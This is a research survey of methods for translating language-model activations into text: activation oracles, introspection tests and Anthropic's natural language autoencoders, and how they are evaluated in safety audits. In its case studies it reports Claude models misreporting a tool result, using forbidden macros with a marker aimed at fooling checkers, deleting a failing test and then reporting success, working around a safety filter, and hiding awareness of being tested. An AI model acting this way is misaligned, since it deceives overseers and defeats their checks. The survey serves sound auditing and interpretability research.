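In activation patching, Qwen completes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a short list of options. The researchers replace its activation at one token, in one block of layers, with the activation from a similar prompt about Rome. The explainer receives the original prompt, the location of the change and the inserted activation. It must predict whether Qwen's answer will change and what it will be.

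In hint removal, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. In both tasks, the answer changed in about half the cases. The table gives the percentage of fully correct predictions.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | Hint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
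| Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted vector | 59.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Llama explained Llama better than Qwen did, scoring 48.6 to Qwen's 41.7 on patching and 63.8 to 56.7 on hint removal, so Qwen was not simply the better explainer. Training was essential for both models. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time.

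Reading the activation contributed surprisingly little. When Qwen explained itself, removing the inserted vector lowered its patching score only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above Llama's score with the vector. When Llama explained itself, it scored 45.2 without the vector, compared with Qwen's 41.7 with it. Most of each model's advantage in explaining itself must therefore have come from something else.

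Hint removal involves no inserted vector, so the explainer is given only the question and the hint. A copy of Qwen probably does better here because it can find out what Qwen would answer by answering the question itself, then compare that answer with the hint. Llama has learned different facts and makes different mistakes, so its answer is a poorer guide to Qwen's.

### Is this introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. Second, the model must represent something about those states, not just compute with them as every model does when it processes text.

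They argue that the advantage found by Li and colleagues follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own coordinates, while another model first has to learn a conversion. They did not test this argument, but the large effect of the pre-trained projection supports it.

The argument does not cover hint removal, because no vector passes between the models. Singh and colleagues discuss a different explanation when they consider work by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. Such a model could simulate its own response and read the answer from that. Simulation would count as privileged access but would not meet the second condition, and it would also explain the hint-removal result well.

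Singh and colleagues examined a different claim of introspection. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when someone had injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections too. Even when "manipulated prompt" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably distinguish prompt changes from injections. They may have detected only that something was unusual. These models had no training in explaining activations, so the result is only weak evidence about the explainers that Li and colleagues trained.

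Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, from Song and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their word choices are) no better than that of other models. According to Singh and colleagues, Song and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer. Hint removal would probably fail this standard, because an outsider with access to Qwen can delete the hint and run the model again.

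Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues to be the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as refrigerators according to randomly generated preferences, without stating those preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices, so it could report preferences it had never read. However, training could have stored those preferences as facts about the model, which it then recalled instead of observing its own decisions.

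Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations that models give for their answers. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

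$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the predictor's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families:

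| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is consistent but small, since explanations from models in other families provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Every substitute came from another family, so the results do not show whether another model from the same family would have done as well as the model itself.

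The test also measures only how well explanations predict behaviour, so a model could do well without being able to describe any of its activations. A good average can also hide bad failures, and across the models, 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

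For an auditor, it matters more whether an unrelated explainer could do as well with well-converted activations than whether any of this counts as introspection. Such an explainer might be less likely to share the subject's errors. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested conversion within one family. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to explain its own features, then used ordinary text to train adapters that converted vectors from two smaller Gemma 3 models.

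With an adapter, the 27B model's explanations of the 1B model's features matched the reference labels slightly more often than the 1B model's own explanations (17 to 39% against 15 to 36%, depending on the test set). The 4B model explained its own features better than the 27B model did (38 to 56% against 32 to 49%). A larger model from the same family can therefore outperform a smaller model that explains itself poorly, without using any labelled features from the smaller model. However, the lead over the 1B model is small and comes from a single training run. The models also share a tokenizer, which makes conversion easier than it would be between models from different developers.

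### Activation oracles

The feature explainers answer one kind of question about one vector, whereas an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about one or more activations. For example, a user could give an oracle three activations from a film review and ask whether the review is positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

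The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the subject's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that position:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The bars denote a vector's length. The formula gives the inserted vector the same length as $h_i$, so users do not have to search for a suitable scale, as they do with SelfIE.

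Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions, taken from LatentQA, about a model's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. No human or model has to label these prediction examples, because the answers are already in the text.

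Each oracle began as a copy of its subject. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it, without further training, on versions of the subject that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, 20 Gemma models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another test, Llama models followed encoded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

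The oracles could also recover some facts that were in a model's weights but not in its input. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly, so asking a model directly works much better than using an oracle when the model will answer.

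These tests are not evidence for or against privileged access, because they did not include oracles from other model families.

### Vague answers, invented details and text inversion

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles and found that their answers were often too vague to falsify. When asked for specifics, the oracles confidently gave made-up details.

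Some of their apparent successes were also misleading. Much of the training rewards an oracle for predicting nearby text, so it can answer questions by reconstructing that text from an activation, which researchers call text inversion. For example, if an activation comes from a message asking for help with a bomb, an oracle that reports "a dangerous request" may have recovered the words of the message without finding out how the model assessed them. An auditor who already has the message would learn nothing new. An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge, since it is a capable language model.

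Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems by changing the training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the subject's written reasoning, split it in two, and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a new benchmark where chance is 0. Adding the other changes, which included feeding in activations from five layers at once, raised the score to 0.435.

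Bauer and colleagues also found that one apparent failure was partly due to how the answers were scored. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time, so it was getting useful information from the activations that its written answers didn't show.

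Repeated sampling can filter out some invented details. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed on it, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The method doesn't filter out mistakes that an oracle makes every time, and agreement makes those mistakes look more reliable.

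Even the improved oracles often hallucinate, and Bauer and colleagues note that reading the model's written reasoning is often just as informative. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result, in which agents with activation oracles and similar tools were no better at predicting how models would behave in altered situations than agents with only transcripts. Bauer and colleagues think the most promising improvement is a better training task. They are especially interested in training by reconstruction, in which one model describes an activation and another has to rebuild it from the description.

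## Claude models translating their own activations into text

In work Anthropic published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to explain the activations of several Claude models. An NLA consists of two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few hundred words of English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those words alone. An explanation counts as good if the recovered activation is close to the original, so training doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the activation means. Most earlier explainers could train only on cases that already had a label or a known answer.

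### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ inserted in place of a word, as in SelfIE. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, which for the main Claude NLAs is about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the explanation $z$, and a trained linear map turns its final activation into a guess, $AR(z)$. After rescaling all activations to length 1, the researchers train both models to reduce the average squared error

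$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $AV(\cdot \mid h)$ is the verbalizer's probability distribution over explanations of $h$. Their measure of success, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), compares this error with $V$, the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{h} \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{V}$$ If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

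Starting the verbalizer and reconstructor as plain copies of the subject did not work. The verbalizer had never received an activation from a deep layer as input, and it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history that stopped partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Opus 4.5 wrote that the name had to be completed and that an account of a cabinet meeting would probably follow. The verbalizer then learned to produce such summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

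Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* later tested how much these guesses affect the final explanations.

Reinforcement learning takes over from there. Each training step has three parts:

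1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor's weights move slightly, so that its guesses from those explanations come closer to the true activations.
3. The verbalizer's weights move towards the explanations that earned a higher reward.

The reward is $-\log \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert$, which rises as the error shrinks. A penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(AV \,\|\, AV_{\text{init}})$, grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from what they were after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between reconstructing well and keeping the original writing style. FVE rose by about the same amount with each doubling of training steps, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

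### Claude in nearly every role

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude models for much more than the explanations:

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Subject | Opus 4.6, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 or Mythos Preview |
| Explainer (the verbalizer) | Fine-tuned copy of the subject |
| Reconstructor | Shortened, fine-tuned copy of the subject |
| Author of the warm-start summaries | Opus 4.5 |
| Judge of whether claims fit the text | Haiku 4.5 |
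| Editor who made test prompts more realistic, and judge of the edits | Claude |
| Investigator and judge in an audit for a planted goal | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

The copies are not always exact. Anthropic explains in the system card for Opus 4.6, the model's safety report, that the verbalizer began as an early training snapshot and was still useful on later snapshots. The verbalizer appears there under an older name, "activation oracle", although it writes free descriptions rather than answering questions.

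The true activation is the only fixed part of this arrangement. As with GPT-4's scores on GPT-2 neurons, the explainer cannot set its own score, but a good score does not show that a person would interpret the text as the reconstructor does. Anthropic therefore looked for other evidence in each of its case studies.

### An English message answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. The verbalizer mentioned Russian at the word "next", several words before "vodka", and at "sitting" it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. This suggests that the mention of vodka was not what first led the model to Russian.

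To check this, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also found that a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at "next". They then ran the verbalizer over five transcripts with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted its mentions of each language with a simple text search. The verbalizer named the language of the reply long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

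The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated a non-English prompt into English but not the response. They searched for such examples and found them.

The training data is the best of these checks because it exists outside the model and anyone at Anthropic could read it. It does not quite prove the cause, which would require retraining the model without the faulty examples. Still, this is a good way to use an explainer to generate hypotheses, because the verbalizer's output suggested where to look and the conclusion no longer depends on that output being correct.

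### The tool that returned 492

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to run code for the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. This could have been a deliberate lie about the tool, and features related to deception were active in the transcript.

The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not in the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive.

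They compared this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Lindsey and colleagues had used the same kind of tracing for the Dallas and Austin example. Here, an "ends in 91" feature that the model had computed while reading the question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Anthropic also had the model continue the conversation as the user. It wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which fits the idea that it represented the report as doubtful.

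The two published accounts give these steps in different orders. In the paper on NLAs, the explanation first comes from the verbalizer, and the graph then confirms it. In the earlier system card, the graph first shows the precomputed answer, and the verbalizer then supports a narrower point, that the model associated its report with deception after making it. The agreement between the methods is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction written down before computing the graph, particularly because the verbalizer produces hundreds of words per token and the reader has to choose which of them matter.

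### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A stronger check is to change the explanation and see whether the subject model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's explanation mentioned a rabbit many times.

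The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations. Subtracting the original from the edited one gave a direction $\Delta$, which they added to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, where the added vector is at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

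This supports the claim about the rabbit but not the rest of the explanation, which also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Both versions of the explanation included this invented line, so most of its effect would cancel in the subtraction. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it did on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

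The result might also show only that adding a vector made from a text full of the word "mouse" makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) that even numbers would earn a reward, and then a user asked for an odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

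This time the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations. Adding the resulting vector at a single token made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector must have carried information about the consequences of the choice. However, the setting was fragile. The model's answers depended heavily on the size of the stated reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

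### Mythos Preview and the imagined grader

Anthropic also used verbalizers in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, where they produced claims about what the model had left unsaid. In one training task, the model had instructions not to use macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The model never mentioned a grader in its output, but according to Anthropic's system card, the verbalizer described the variable as a compliance marker for potential checkers and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

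A reader of the script could probably guess that variable's purpose from its name. The second case depends more on the verbalizer. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explanations for about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and at least one mentioned a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

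Sparse autoencoder features partly supported the verbalizer's reading. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the theme recurred over so many tokens, and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the missing feature. This may well be right, since autoencoders do have gaps, but it means that Anthropic counted the autoencoder's agreement as support while attributing its disagreement to a gap. The system prompt had told the model that most of its reward depended on the tests, so the idea of a grader was in the text from the start. Anthropic did not test whether the supposed thoughts about grading affected what the model did in either case.

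### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Recent Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, and a model could also represent this without writing it. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who is about to have it replaced is having an affair. The model declined to blackmail the engineer. In the transcript the researchers chose as an example, its reasoning didn't mention any suspicion of a test, but the verbalizer wrote "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

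To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the verbalizer on each one. A transcript counted as showing test awareness if an automated grader flagged at least one of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. So the grader classifies explanations much as people do, but this agreement doesn't establish whether the explanations are right about Opus 4.6.

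The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never once mentioned being tested. Some of the individual figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers:

| Source of transcripts | Share with test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
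| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as the approximate background noise level, but with 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The much lower rate on Claude.ai is somewhat reassuring.

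Flagging a transcript on the strength of one token in 50 also magnifies small error rates. If the verbalizer and grader together produced a false alarm on one token in a thousand, independently each time, the share of transcripts with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or nearly 5%. The method can miss things too. On the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant remark. Even explanations at neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only for comparisons, and an awareness rate of 20% does not mean that the model thought it was in a test 20% of the time.

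Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, they checked whether the measure moved in the right direction under three manipulations:

- **Tests against real use.** Awareness was generally higher on evaluations than on ordinary traffic.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a similar prompt without the announcement. Adding this vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
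- **Realistic rewording.** Claude rewrote the prompts from 11 evaluations to resemble normal requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Two of these manipulations change the text itself, so text inversion could explain their results. The verbalizer may have recovered the gist of the prompt and inferred that it looked like an exam. This is a serious possibility because the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and can presumably recognize the same benchmarks, and some of its explanations mentioned SWE-bench by name. Steering is better evidence because it changes the model's internal state directly. It shows that the verbalizer detects a test-awareness signal when researchers add one, but not how often it reports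 one that is absent.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic translated the activations at only one token per turn, the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. After Anthropic removed transcripts that mentioned testing, 7.6% of the remaining turns in its automated audits showed test awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed test awareness. A simpler detector built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, although both flagged some of the same transcripts.

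Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios that provoked the most unspoken awareness of being tested. But when it suppressed representations of test awareness in an earlier version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, mainly helping users with misuse. So at least some of the model's good behaviour in the tests may have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

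### Hidden codes and invented details

The training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not a person can understand it, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. This seems to have begun in early runs without the warm start, where FVE rose while some explanations became garbled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes by altering finished explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If information were hidden in the order of the points or the exact choice of words, reordering or rephrasing would destroy it and FVE would drop sharply. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but these edits also remove ordinary content.

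That is good evidence against a code in the wording, but a code can also lie in what the words mean. If the verbalizer wrote "the model suspects a test" whenever an activation represented exam-like text, the reconstructor would learn to treat the phrase as "exam-like text" and rebuild the activation accurately. Translating the phrase into French would preserve the error. The explainer and simulator that both use "city" to mean "capital" have the same problem, but here the two models train together on a shared reward, which can reinforce such conventions.

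Plain inventions are easier to catch. The researchers ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text, and had Haiku 4.5 extract the claims about that text and check each one. Accuracy fell as claims became more specific:

| Type of claim | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | Highest |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong | Lower |
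| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | Lowest |

Most false claims were still related to the text. In the Korean example, the verbalizer named a real source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not include. The researchers also compared explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and distrust isolated details. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a systematic misreading would recur too.

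They also tried using the reconstructor to check claims by deleting one at a time and measuring how much the error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found, by contrast, that confabulation grew during training.

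Training made the explanations more informative on five tasks with known answers for all three Claude models tested. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6's NLA on a classification task. The researchers point out that a model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks can therefore be used to compare NLAs, but not to show that an NLA is needed.

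All the accuracy figures are for claims about the text, because Haiku 4.5 could check only those. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader". The text doesn't show whether these are true, and their error rate could be higher or lower.

### Might a verbalizer be more honest than its subject?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using a verbalizer to find out whether a model suspects a test, even though asking the model afterwards is simpler. First, a model that is asked can look back over the whole conversation and notice clues that it had not put together at the time, while the verbalizer receives a single activation and so has less to reason from. Second, a deceptive model may lie. The verbalizer is rewarded for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so its report may be honest even where the model's own answer would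 not be.

A copy of a deceptive model, used as an auditor, might inherit the model's tendency to deceive, but training for reconstruction works against this. If an activation represents an intention to conceal something, a verbalizer that leaves the intention out of its description makes the reconstruction worse and receives a lower reward.

When a verbalizer omits something, the effect on reconstruction depends on how much of the activation's variation that thing accounts for. Suppose that concealment accounts for 1% of the variation in a model's activations. Never mentioning it would lower the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by about 0.01, while current NLAs already fall 0.2 to 0.4 short of full reconstruction. Training therefore rewards honesty, but the incentive may be very weak for the very facts an auditor wants. Training discourages invented claims even less, because the reconstructor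 can learn to ignore false claims that carry no information. The penalty for drifting from the warm start also keeps the verbalizer close to its initial habits of description, good or bad.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the argument as a possibility and concede several related limits. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it can add its own inferences, and its phrases can't be traced back to the parts of the activation that prompted them. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. With enough further training, the explanations could still turn into a code or into copies of the input. The current explanations already quote the input in places, although a limit of under 500 tokens keeps them from reproducing a long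 text.

The compute required also limits how the method can be used. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips after the warm start was finished, and the Claude models need far more compute. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript in full takes five million. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. They have to choose which parts of a long transcript to translate, and may miss signs of deception in the rest.

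### Does a translation help to predict behaviour?

In August 2026, some of the same researchers tested NLAs on a task where the right answers came from experiments (Karvonen, Ong et al., *Would This Change Your Answer?*). They collected unexpected behaviours from two models and edited the prompts to find what caused each one, sampling 30 responses to every version. A separate agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

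None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone, for predictors from three model families and after several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The translations helped in some cases. When a Gemma model made a coding error, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which led the predictor to the true cause, misleading parameter names. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the link between them.

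The behaviours in this test were simpler than those in system cards, and a model's representation of an elaborate deception might be easier to read. System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, not what it would have done otherwise, though Karvonen and colleagues point out that the second kind of claim is often implicit in the first. In one episode, a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from using a dangerous setting, and the model tried a workaround, which the filter also caught. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's explanations indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have tried a workaround it considered illegitimate, and reading activations provides little evidence for this.

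Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with what a careful reader could conclude from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the finding about the `No_macro_used` variable came from the verbalizer and how much from the variable's name.

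## Outside tests of whether the translations are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders could test the method without access to Claude. Most of them used the NLAs for two fairly small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B.

### False summaries, accurate reconstructions

Zhang and Turner made several altered versions of the guesses that Claude writes for the warm start and trained a separate NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on each.

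In one version, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all explanations within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. A sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses part of a 150-token limit. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

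False statements lasted much longer. Zhang and Turner had Claude replace its guesses with false statements on related subjects. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later compared the finished explanations with 1,000 new texts and judged how many of their claims were true of the text.

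| Measure | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that started from false guesses reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made it very slightly more truthful and made the ordinary NLA less truthful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the result as evidence that training for reconstruction does not by itself produce explanations a reader can trust without checking.

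The experiment used one small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes are true, as are 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen NLA for which 7.6% of claims were plausible. FVE therefore doesn't reliably show which of two NLAs for different models is more truthful.

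### How false text can rebuild an activation

One possible reason is that the reconstructor needs only a small part of the text. Explanations from the open NLAs usually have three short paragraphs, on the kind of document, the surrounding passage and the final token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that, for the Gemma NLA, deleting the first two paragraphs hardly affected reconstruction, while deleting the last one made it much worse. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on the last paragraph alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly.

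The Gemma test also found that activations were easy to reconstruct at whole words but hard at punctuation and spaces. A word like "rhythmic" narrows down what the model is processing, while a colon can appear almost anywhere. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview translated activations at the colon after "Assistant". If Claude NLAs follow the same pattern, reconstruction there is relatively poor, although the activation may also hold more about the coming reply.

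The other explanation is that the false claims follow a consistent pattern. Suppose the verbalizer mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text is about Latin American crafts. The reconstructor can learn this association and recover the real topic from a sentence that would mislead any human reader. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from data that look meaningless to people. Their result with the last paragraph supports the first explanation, but both could be true.

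### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this weakness comes from the training goal itself, so better training data would not remove it. The argument has four steps:

1. A reconstruction score measures whether an explanation contains enough information to recover the activation.
2. To recover it, the text only has to identify the activation. It does not have to describe what the activation does.
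3. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it in producing the output.
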